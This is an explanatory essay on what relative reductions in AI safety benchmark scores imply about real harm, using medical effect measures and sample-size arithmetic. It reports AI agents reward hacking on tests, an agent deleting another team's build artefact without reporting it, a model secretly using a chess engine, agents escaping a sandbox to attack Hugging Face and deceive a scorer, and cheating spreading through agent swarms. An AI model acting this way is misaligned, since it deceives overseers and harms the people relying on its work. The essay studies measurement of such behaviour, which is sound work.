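# Translating relative safety benchmark scores into real-world risk reduction

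## What a percentage reduction on a safety test measures

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI system does something its makers or users do not want, such as helping with a crime or cheating on a task. It has a fixed set of prompts or tasks, a rule for scoring what the system does with each, and a figure that summarises the scores, usually a rate. Developers and outside testers use these rates to compare models, and they often state the comparison as a percentage. For example, they might say that a new model fails 90% less often than the old one. This percentage describes a change in test results, and working out what it implies about harm to people is a further, harder step.

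HarmBench is a simple example of a safety test. It contains 400 requests for help with things like cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm, and a classifier (a second AI model that sorts text) marks each reply as safe or unsafe. The failure rate is the share of test items, or of real conversations outside the test, in which the system does the unwanted thing. A model that gives 20 unsafe replies to the 400 requests has a failure rate of 5%. Even this test has more than one version. The scores on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page come from a run that put each request to the models directly, while the original test applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier, so a 5% failure rate on one is not the same result as 5% on the other.

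Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for safety and security, launched a much larger set of tests in December 2026. One of the 17 benchmarks on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the rate of cheating by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a file system or a web browser. This cheating is called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary they should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such run, in which an agent assigned to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB artefact that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

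Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% according to Faisal. Astra's rate was therefore 98.7% lower than Flash's.

### Relative and absolute reduction

A percentage reduction needs a baseline, which may be the previous model, a rival's model, or the same model without its safeguards. The absolute reduction is the baseline rate minus the new rate, and the relative reduction is that difference divided by the baseline rate. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the baseline at 62.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%, the absolute reduction is 62.0 percentage points and the relative reduction is 62.0 / 62.8, or 98.7%.

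The size of a relative reduction depends heavily on the baseline. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the worst of the 20 models, so almost any model compares well with it. Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, which is a 90% reduction relative to Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, but a 27% reduction relative to Astra's sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%.

A relative reduction also leaves out how common the failure was to begin with. Each row of this table describes a 50% relative reduction.

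| Baseline rate | New rate | Absolute reduction | Failures avoided per million occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5 percentage points | 50,000 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 percentage points | 5,000 |
| 10 in a million | 5 in a million | 5 in a million | 5 |

A developer could truthfully describe any of the three as a halving. The absolute figures are not enough to rank them by importance either, because five fewer successful requests for help with a nerve agent might well matter more than 50,000 fewer rude replies.

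A relative reduction is also subject to sampling error in both of the rates it compares, and that error can be large when the rates are low. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and the older Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%, a relative reduction of 71%. But Faisal reports a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%, which means the reduction could be anywhere from 45% to 91%, even before counting the uncertainty in the older model's rate. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, by contrast, is far too wide for chance to explain.

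### What the score counts

A failure rate counts whatever the scoring rule defines as failure, and small changes to the test can change it a lot. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model is told that the test is of "your ability" to play chess and has access to a strong chess program on the same machine. Astra used the program in all 20 runs, won 19 games, drew the other, and never disclosed what it had done. Hoang then added a file defining the model's own ability as what it could work out by its own reasoning, and Astra used the program in none of five runs. Five runs are few (a model that cheated 45% of the time would still not cheat in any of five runs about one time in twenty), but the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to attribute to luck. The failure rate in the first 20 runs was 100% if using the program was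 cheating, or zero if it was a fair reading of a loose instruction by a model trained to use tools, and which interpretation is right is open to argument.

A safety test can count only the failures that are detected. Detection usually relies on human inspection or on a language model acting as judge, both of which can be unreliable, according to Efroni. Efroni's benchmark avoids this problem by planting cheats in the tasks that a program can recognise automatically. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor that reviews a model's full sequence of reasoning and actions. It reports its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

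A monitor that misses some cheating still measures the relative reduction correctly if it misses the same share of each model's cheating. Suppose it catches half. True rates of 20% and 10% will then appear as 10% and 5%, so the relative reduction is still 50%, but the absolute reduction appears as 5 percentage points instead of 10. The relative reduction will be wrong if the newer model's cheating is harder to spot. If both models cheat 20% of the time, and the monitor catches half of the older model's cheating but only a quarter of the newer one's, the measured rates will again be 10% and 5%, even though the true rate has not changed.

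The size of the reduction also varies by hazard. In Gray Swan's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate is 90% lower than Gemini 4 Neon's, and the chance that a single attempt breaks its safeguards is 75% lower for chemical misuse (1.4% against 5.7%) and 53% lower for biological misuse (2.9% against 6.2%). On indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, Faisal reports that the order reverses and Google's newest models are among the strongest.

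Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines the results of five evaluations into a single score in its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. According to *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), four are the company's own versions of public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench), and the company wrote the fifth to test whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that measured only refusals. The index therefore takes a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the first.

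An index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones is a sensible way to rank products, but a percentage change in it is hard to interpret. Suppose the index is a weighted average in which refusals count double. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 80. If its developer raises the second figure to 90%, the score rises to 90, although the model responds to harmful requests exactly as before. A model that refuses 75% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones also scores 80. Raising its refusal rate to 90% also brings the score to 90, but this change does reduce harmful answers. Because the index rises by the same amount in both cases, it isn't enough on its own to determine whether harmful answers fell.

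The index is also deliberately narrow. Artificial Analysis began with harms that nearly everyone condemns, including offensive hacking, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It left for later areas where the right response depends on judgement or context, such as bias, manipulation and data privacy. A model could therefore improve on everything the index covers while becoming more likely to flatter its users into bad decisions.

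### From score to behaviour, and from behaviour to harm

When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals [evaluations] someone built", according to its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes safety grades for chat models, warns that its tests have only negative predictive power. A bad result exposes a weakness, but a good result means only that the testers did not find a critical one. The grades are also relative. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade indicates that a model poses no more risk than a reference system on the hazards tested, using single artificial prompts rather than prompts written by real malicious or vulnerable users.

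Anthropic's guidance describes what a safety evaluation measures in two different ways. The fuller description is the model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. The shorter one is whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. A grader can settle the second by reading the reply. If a user asks about the dose of a drug, for example, the grader can tell whether the answer is correct, but not whether anyone took the wrong dose or what happened to them.

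A failure rate on a safety test is what medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, a measure they use in place of the final outcome because it is quicker or cheaper to measure, or occurs more often. The final outcome is the harm that people care about, such as injury, death or financial loss. For example, a trial may record blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. Surrogates can work well, but some treatments have improved a surrogate and left patients no better off, or even worse off. Similarly, halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm its outputs cause.

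How well a score supports a claim depends on how broad the claim is. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether what someone claims matches what they tested. Its worked example is GPQA, a capability benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. The paper argues that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but largely fails to support the claim that it reasons like a graduate. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) applies much the same test to safety evaluations and illustrates it with a lab example. A paper reports that a treatment suppresses production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. The cells would also contain less if they broke the protein down faster.

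Gray Swan's figures are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash on these 25 scenarios. They also give a company some reason to expect less cheating on its own tasks, especially if those tasks are similar to the scenarios. They do not show that switching from Flash to Astra would prevent 98.7% of the harm.

For a percentage reduction on a safety test to mean the same reduction in harm, the score must predict how the system behaves in use, and that behaviour must predict harm. If people give the new model as many tasks as they gave the old one, a halved test score means halved harm when the failure rate in use also halves and the remaining failures do as much damage, on average, as the old ones did. Errors in the two predictions could cancel, but this can't be relied on. If a model fails half as often in use but its failures do three times as much damage on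 average, it does 50% more harm than its predecessor.

There is some reason to think that cheating on a test is evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Cawley (2026) draws this inference in the title of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. He also cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. These cases make it hard to dismiss cheating as a quirk of tests, but they don't show how much misconduct outside a test would fall for a given fall in the test score.

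A model may not have a single rate of misbehaviour, because its behaviour can depend on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time once they had seen a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Suppose one model cheats in 20% of runs when tested alone and another in 2%, a relative reduction of 90%. If seeing an accepted cheat raised both rates to 94%, there would be no reduction in teams where that happened.

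The second link is also weak, since most misbehaviour does little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. A language model sorted them by severity: 40.7% did no real damage, 38.1% caused a loss that the user could recover, 17.1% took real effort to fix, and 3.4%, or 121 reports, involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than a skipped unit test, so the true share of severe cases could be lower. A new model that eliminated every incident in the two mildest groups would cut the count by 79% without preventing any of the 121 most severe incidents.

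## How a percentage reduction changes when the setting changes

A developer that halves a failure rate on a test may not have halved it in real use, where the baseline rate and the mix of requests may differ and people may be able to try again as often as they like. Each difference can change the percentage reduction, even if the test scores every item correctly. Medical researchers have argued about the same problem for decades, because the patients in a drug trial are often healthier than the patients who later take the drug.

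### Five measures of one change

If p0 is the baseline failure rate and p1 is the new rate, the risk ratio is p1/p0, and the relative reduction is one minus the risk ratio. The risk difference is p1 − p0, and the absolute reduction is p0 − p1. The odds ratio is p1/(1 − p1) divided by p0/(1 − p0). The survival ratio is (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), which compares how often the failure does not happen. The number needed to treat is one divided by the absolute reduction. For a drug, this is the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one bad outcome, and for an AI model, it would be the number of conversations a company must move to the new model to avoid one failure.

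Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give an example of blood pressure drugs and strokes over five years. The drugs reduce the risk of stroke by 40%, both in patients who start with a risk of 15 in 1,000 and in patients who start with a risk of 200 in 1,000. Doctors would have to treat 167 of the low-risk patients to prevent one stroke, but only 13 of the high-risk patients.

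The risk ratio is the same in both of those groups, so a doctor could safely use one group's ratio for the other, but it isn't always the same across groups. Suppose a new model fails on 25% of a test's items and its predecessor failed on 50%. The risk ratio is 1/2, and the odds fall from 1 to 1/3, so the odds ratio is 1/3. In a setting where the old model fails 1% of the time, a constant risk ratio implies a new rate of 0.5%. A constant odds ratio instead lowers the odds from 1/99 to 1/297 and the rate to 0.34%, a relative reduction of 66%. Where the old model fails 90% of the time, the same odds ratio lowers the odds from 9 to 3 and the rate to 75%, a relative reduction of only 17%.

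| Measure held constant | Value for a fall from 50% to 25% | New rate from a 1% baseline | New rate from a 90% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.5 | 0.5% | 45% |
| Odds ratio | 1/3 | 0.34% | 75% |
| Risk difference | −25 percentage points | impossible (below zero) | 65% |
| Survival ratio | 1.5 | impossible (below zero) | 85% |

All four measures describe the original reduction correctly. To predict the effect in another setting, a developer has to decide which of them, if any, will stay the same.

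### Which measure stays constant

Daniel, Farewell and Huitfeldt (2024) explain in *Does God toss logistic coins?* that at most one of these measures can stay constant as the baseline varies, unless the treatment has no effect. Data from a narrow range of baselines may not be enough to identify which one. When failures are rare, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost equal, so assuming that either is constant fits data from a trial in healthy people equally well. The two assumptions can imply very different results for sicker patients.

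Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, argue that researchers should replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio. They use Bayes' theorem and treat an exposure like a diagnostic test. In their hypothetical example, 77% of people with lung cancer smoked heavily, compared with 58% of people without it. If those two percentages stay fixed, the odds ratio is 2.4 however common the cancer is, while the risk ratio falls from 2.2 when 10% of people have cancer to 1.1 when 90% do. They also examined 140,620 trials from the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews, and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was.

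Their critics replied that holding the 77% and the 58% fixed amounts to assuming a constant odds ratio, so the calculation can't show that real odds ratios are constant. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?*, also objected to pooling trials of unrelated treatments, which could hide a pattern within each treatment. They examined 40,243 Cochrane meta-analyses (statistical summaries of several trials of the same question) separately. In most of them, the odds ratio was higher where the baseline risk was lower, and in nearly half, the correlation between the two was stronger than 0.5, positive or negative.

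That evidence is weaker than the number of meta-analyses suggests. Some contained only three trials, and with so few, a strong correlation often arises by chance. Chance also pushes the correlation in the direction that Xiao and colleagues found, because a control group that happens to have few bad outcomes lowers the measured baseline and raises the measured odds ratio. Even so, the evidence undermines the claim that odds ratios are constant in general. A later reply, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (Xiao, Chu and colleagues, 2021), compared both ratios across 20,198 meta-analyses and concluded that neither is constant everywhere.

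*The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022) restates the case for the odds ratio, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats one of its arguments, that a single risk ratio cannot hold across widely varying baselines because rates cannot exceed 100%. For example, no treatment can double a baseline risk of 60%. This limit is a drawback of the risk ratio for treatments that raise a risk, but it matters less for safety improvements, because any rate can be halved.

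Researchers agree more that risk differences carry over poorly from one setting to another. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference*, reanalysed 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses. By the most common method, 48% showed no variation between trials beyond sampling error when they used risk differences, compared with about 56% when they used either risk ratios or odds ratios. They caution that their measure of variation is uncertain, especially when trials are few or outcomes are rare.

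Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, proposed in 1958 that the choice of effect measure should depend on whether the treatment raises or lowers risk. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021), which takes its title from Sheps's paper, gives a causal argument for the proposal. Suppose penicillin prevents rheumatic fever in the three quarters of patients who have a susceptible strain of bacteria and can metabolise the drug, and does nothing for the rest. It will then prevent three quarters of the cases that would otherwise have occurred, so the risk ratio is 0.25 at every baseline risk. Penicillin also causes anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in people with a particular allergy. In this case the drug harms people who would otherwise have been fine, so the survival ratio stays constant instead.

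The choice of ratio can greatly change the predicted risk. An Israeli study reported that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. A doctor who applied that ratio to a patient with a 1% baseline risk would predict 3.2%. The survival ratio from the same study gives about 1.0027%, which Huitfeldt and colleagues find much more realistic.

Their argument rests on the strong assumptions that the treatment never works in the opposite direction and that the people it affects are no more or less likely than others to have a high baseline risk. It is also theoretical, although they cite earlier evidence that risk ratios are fairly stable for treatments that reduce risk. Daniel and colleagues show that the odds ratio can stay constant in this kind of model, but only under the stranger assumption that the causes of the outcome and the causes of the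 treatment's success are related in a precise way that depends on the odds ratio itself.

The same reasoning gives a sensible default for AI safeguards. A filter that blocked a random half of all harmful replies would halve the failure rate at any baseline, so the risk ratio would carry over. But an update that caused failures in a random 1% of conversations would raise a 1% failure rate to about 2%, which a developer might report as a doubling. At a 10% baseline, the same update would raise the rate to 10.9%, not 20%.

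A ratio also changes when the count includes failures that the fix could not have prevented. *Choosing a sensible contrast makes "prevalence bias" irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials* discusses a bowel cancer trial in which some participants already had cancer when screening began. The risk ratio ranges from 0.48 to 0.82 depending on how many of these cases researchers exclude, while the risk difference and the survival ratio stay the same. Scoring mistakes in a safety test can have a similar effect. If a model's true failure rate falls by 50%, from 5% to 2.5%, but false alarms add 3 percentage points to both figures, the measured rate falls by 31%, from 8% to 5.5%.

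### When the mix of requests changes

Most safety tests average results across several categories of request, and may weight those categories very differently from real use. For example, if a test has two equally weighted categories and a model fails on 20% of items in the first and 2% in the second, the overall failure rate is 11%. A fix that lowers the first rate to 8% and leaves the second unchanged lowers the overall rate to 5%, a relative reduction of 55%.

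If the first category makes up only 2% of real traffic, the old failure rate in use is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 2%, or 2.36%. The new one is 0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 2%, or 2.12%. The reduction is 10%, even though the failure rates within each category are the same as on the test.

The overall risk ratio is an average of the category risk ratios, weighted by each category's share of the old model's failures rather than its share of requests. This follows from a formula in *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025). In the example, the fix removes 60% of failures in the first category and none in the second. The first category accounts for 91% of the old model's failures on the test but 17% in use, so the fix reduces total failures by 55% on the test and 10% in use.

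A different mix of categories can even turn a reduction into an increase. If the fix also raised the second category's failure rate from 2% to 2.5%, the test would still show a 52% reduction, but the failure rate in use would rise by 11%.

Odds ratios have a further problem, which statisticians call non-collapsibility. The overall odds ratio can differ from the odds ratio within each category, even when every category has the same one. In an example adapted from Xiao and colleagues' 2020 paper, if a fix takes one category from 80% to 60% and another, equally common, from 40% to 20%, the odds ratio is 0.375 in each. But the overall rate falls from 60% to 40%, an odds ratio of 0.44. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) found in simulations that the overall odds ratio also shifts with the mix of categories, even when the effect within each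 is the same. By contrast, a risk ratio that is the same in every category is also the overall risk ratio, whatever the mix.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when a researcher can correct for such differences. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and ask what the effect would be in New York, where people are older on average. Write P for probabilities in Los Angeles and Q for probabilities in New York. The answer is

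Q(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · Q(z)

In this formula, x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group, while "do(x)" means that the researcher assigns the treatment instead of observing who takes it. The formula averages the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population. For a safety test, x is the model, y is a failure and z is the category of request. The 2.12% above comes from this formula with two categories.

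The formula is valid only if people of the same age would respond to the treatment the same way in both cities. The equivalent condition for a safety test is that test prompts and real requests in the same category produce failures at the same rate. The test also has to cover every category that occurs in use, and the developer has to know how common each one is.

Pearl and Bareinboim's second example shows how the main condition can fail. Suppose the researchers don't know anyone's age and sort people by language skills instead. New Yorkers with a given skill level might be much older than Los Angeles residents with the same level, and so respond differently to the treatment. Labels such as "cybercrime" could cause the same problem, since one label covers both crude requests and disguised ones. If the test contains mostly crude requests and real attackers send mostly disguised ones, reweighting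 by label won't correct the result, so the measured distance between test prompts and real traffic matters.

The mix of requests may also depend on the model. If a new model refuses more often, people may reword their requests or break them into smaller steps, and the old model's traffic would then give the wrong weights. Pearl and Bareinboim treat this kind of case separately. The correct weights are the shares that would occur with the new model.

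Adjusting for many characteristics does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Robertson, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures*, tried to apply the results of a lung cancer screening trial with 51,274 participants to the US population. They used a national survey sample of 951 people who met the trial's main entry criteria, and adjusted for age, smoking history, existing illnesses and several other characteristics. The method still underestimated the six-year risk of death without CT screening by about 7%.

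Robertson and colleagues then carried over only the risk ratios and took the baseline risk from the survey participants' own death records. They estimated that CT screening would reduce deaths over six years by 1.23 percentage points. Because the baseline came from the survey participants, its match with the survey isn't evidence that the ratios carried over correctly. But the approach avoids one source of error. An AI developer could copy it by measuring the old model's failure rate in real use and multiplying it, category by category, by the risk ratio from the test.

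### When people can try again

The calculations so far cover a single attempt, but an attacker may be able to try many times and need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Halving p from 10% to 5% lowers the chance of success within 50 attempts from 99.5% to 92%, a relative reduction of only 7%. To halve the attacker's chance over 50 attempts, the developer would have to cut p by 86%, to about 1.4%.

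When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is very small, halving it also roughly halves the chance of success within 50 attempts. If p is 1 in 10,000, halving it lowers that chance from about 0.5% to about 0.25%.

Gray Swan's single-attempt attack success rates for chemical misuse, 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, lie between these cases. Over 50 independent attempts, the chances of at least one success would be 51% and 95%, and the relative reduction would shrink from 75% to 47%.

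In practice, repeated attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose a model always answers one particular tenth of harmful requests and never answers the others. Repeating a request would not help the attacker, and halving the number of requests the model answers would halve the attacker's chance of success, however many times they repeated the same request. Most models probably fall between this extreme and full independence, so a developer would do better to measure success over many attempts than to calculate it from the success rate for a single attempt.

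Even with independent attempts, halving p from 10% to 5% raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs from 10 to 20, which matters if attempts are expensive or if the developer bans accounts that make too many. The formula for repeated attempts matters most when a single success is enough to do the harm. If each failure instead does separate damage, as when an agent deletes files it should have kept, halving p halves the expected number of failures over any number of tasks.

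Reductions that a developer measures on a fixed set of attacks can also shrink when attackers adapt.

### How a weak baseline inflates a percentage

A new model might fail 50% less often than its predecessor, but 95% less often than the same model with its safeguards switched off. The 95% figure is useful for judging the safeguards, but customers who upgrade from the previous model will see at most a 50% reduction in failures.

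A weak baseline can also make a single safeguard look more effective than it will be in practice. Imagine that a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model with no safety training. It answers 400 of them, and a new filter blocks 360 of those answers, a reduction of 90%. Most of the blocked answers were to crudely worded requests. A model with safety training refuses nearly all the crude requests by itself and answers only 40 of the 1,000. If the filter blocks 10 of those 40, the reduction is 25%. The same filter achieves a smaller reduction because safety training has already removed the easy failures. The risk ratio does not stay constant here because the failures that the filter can catch are not a random share of the total.

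The baseline in a study may also differ from the baseline in the target population. In the lung cancer trial, the comparison group had annual chest X-rays, while the survey participants had no screening. Robertson and colleagues treated the two as equivalent because another large trial had found no difference in mortality between them. An AI developer that compares a new model with an unprotected one would need similar evidence before applying the percentage reduction to people who already use a protected model.

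The most useful baseline is usually whatever people would otherwise use. For a company upgrading its customer service system, that is its current version. For a new product, it may be a competitor's model or no AI system at all, so the same test score could mean lower risk for some users and higher risk for others.

### Reporting relative and absolute effects

How researchers present a result affects what readers do with it. Colnet and colleagues cite two experiments from 1992, by Naylor and colleagues and by Forrow and colleagues, in which physicians' willingness to treat patients depended on the scale used to describe the benefit. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, published in January 2026, cites further studies in which patients and clinicians often judged a treatment's benefit differently when they saw absolute rather than relative measures.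 These studies concern medical decisions, but there is little reason to expect people who buy or regulate AI systems to respond differently.

The 2010 version of CONSORT, the main set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, recommends that researchers present both absolute and relative effects for outcomes that either happen or don't. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since replaced that version, and the 2026 protocol still describes reporting both as CONSORT's recommendation.

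*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the 2010 guidelines, explains that relative effects are generally more stable than absolute effects when the baseline risk changes. This makes them more useful for predicting results elsewhere, but on their own they can lead readers to overestimate an effect on a rare outcome. One of its examples compares two types of drug that reduce stomach acid. In one group, 18.3% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 17.5% in the other. The researchers reported a risk ratio of 1.05 and a risk difference of 0.93 percentage points, each with a confidence interval.

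According to the 2026 protocol, reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trials follow the recommendation to report both relative and absolute effects, and researchers usually omit the absolute ones. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, which found the 8%, suggests that a simpler rule might be enough. If researchers report the rate in each group and either kind of effect, readers arguably have all the information they need.

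That rule would suit safety tests too, with one addition. If a developer published both models' failure rates for each category, along with the number of items, readers could calculate any of the five measures and reweight the results for their own traffic, neither of which they can do from a headline reduction of 55% alone.

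## What audits of safety tests have found

Researchers can audit a safety test without watching anyone use an AI system, by counting its prompts, reading them, and looking for patterns in the scores of many models. These audits, most of them from 2026, can identify tests so small or narrow that readers can learn little from a percentage reduction, even about how the models behave. They can't measure how much harm a better score prevents.

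### How many prompts a test needs

Developers often report that a model gave no harmful replies at all in some category. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result like this should change anyone's mind. Suppose the model's true failure rate is either p_u, which would be unacceptable, or a lower rate p_s, which would be acceptable. If the n prompts are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p_u)^n at the higher rate and (1 − p_s)^n at the lower one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

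[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero almost rules out the higher rate.

AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 harmful requests. If a new model fails on none of them, that is good evidence that the failure rate on such requests has halved from 1%, but very weak evidence that it has halved from 0.1%. Suppose someone thinks the old rate and the halved rate are equally likely for the new model. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of (0.99/0.995)^520, or 0.07, which lowers the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance falls only to 44%.

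At the rarer rates, one failure in 520 raises the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 61% (a likelihood ratio of 1.54), so it is stronger evidence than a clean result. At the more common rates, one failure is still evidence for the lower rate, because a model that failed 1% of the time would fail about five times on average.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the result also puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the true failure rate, with 95% confidence (the rule of three). For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. That is useful if the concern is a failure in one of every 100 conversations, but not if one in 10,000 would be too many. A model that fails on one request in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, a developer would need 2,995 prompts.

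Percentage reductions are harder to establish because both models' failure rates are uncertain. According to Kaur, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The chance is 23% with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 19% with HarmBench's 400. On 520 prompts, the old model would average about five failures and the new one two or three. The new model would fail at least as often as the old one in more than a fifth of such comparisons, even though its true failure rate is half as high.

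The figure of 3,679 assumes that the two sets of results are independent. If a developer gives both models the same prompts and compares the results prompt by prompt, the test takes about a third as many prompts in the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also failed. Detecting a change also takes far fewer prompts when failures are more common. By Kaur's method, about 340 prompts per model are enough to detect a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 5%.

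Kaur presents the paper as a defence of safety tests against the view that they are nearly worthless. Tests of ordinary size give useful information about common failures, and a developer can work out in advance what conclusions a clean result would support. The table shows how many prompts are needed, assuming every reply is clean and the acceptable rate is half the rate in the column heading.

| What the clean result achieves | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
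|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Would happen less than 5% of the time at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds of the higher rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts the odds of the higher rate a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

At a failure rate of 1%, AdvBench is large enough for the first three rows. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, would need the fourth. If the failure rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean replies would not halve those odds. Kaur argues that developers worried about harms this rare should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger tests.

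All of these failure rates are assumptions that Kaur took from published estimates, which are sparse for the most advanced models. The only information about each test used in the calculation is its size. The results show what a test of a given size could detect at a given failure rate, not how often any current model fails.

The calculations also treat every prompt as an independent draw. Test developers often write a family of prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between replies within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur chose these values for illustration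 and did not measure the correlation in any test.

When a test samples several responses to each prompt, counting failures by prompt can obscure the failure rate per response. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. If each prompt counts once, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

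Developers can learn more from each trial by red-teaming, in which skilled attackers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Suppose a red team would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, meaning that this result is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If an unsafe model gave unsafe replies to 0.1% of prompts and a safe one to 0.05%, a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean replies to provide the same evidence. But if the team would also succeed against a safe model 90% of the time, its failure would provide no evidence. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers have tried the same attacks on models they already know to be safe or unsafe.

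### What the tests cover

Even a very large test can only estimate how a model would respond to more prompts of the same kind. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give sufficient conditions for that estimate: the model is independent of the test data, the items are a random sample from one population, and there are enough of them. For a broader claim, such as that a model is safer for the public, they recommend listing the assumptions needed to infer it from the score, looking for evidence on each, and narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports.

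Safety tests often fall short of the second condition because their developers tend to write or select prompts instead of sampling them from real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) cover only known risks that their developers defined in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of anticipated risks, for example by automatically generating new attacks, and only seven go beyond that.

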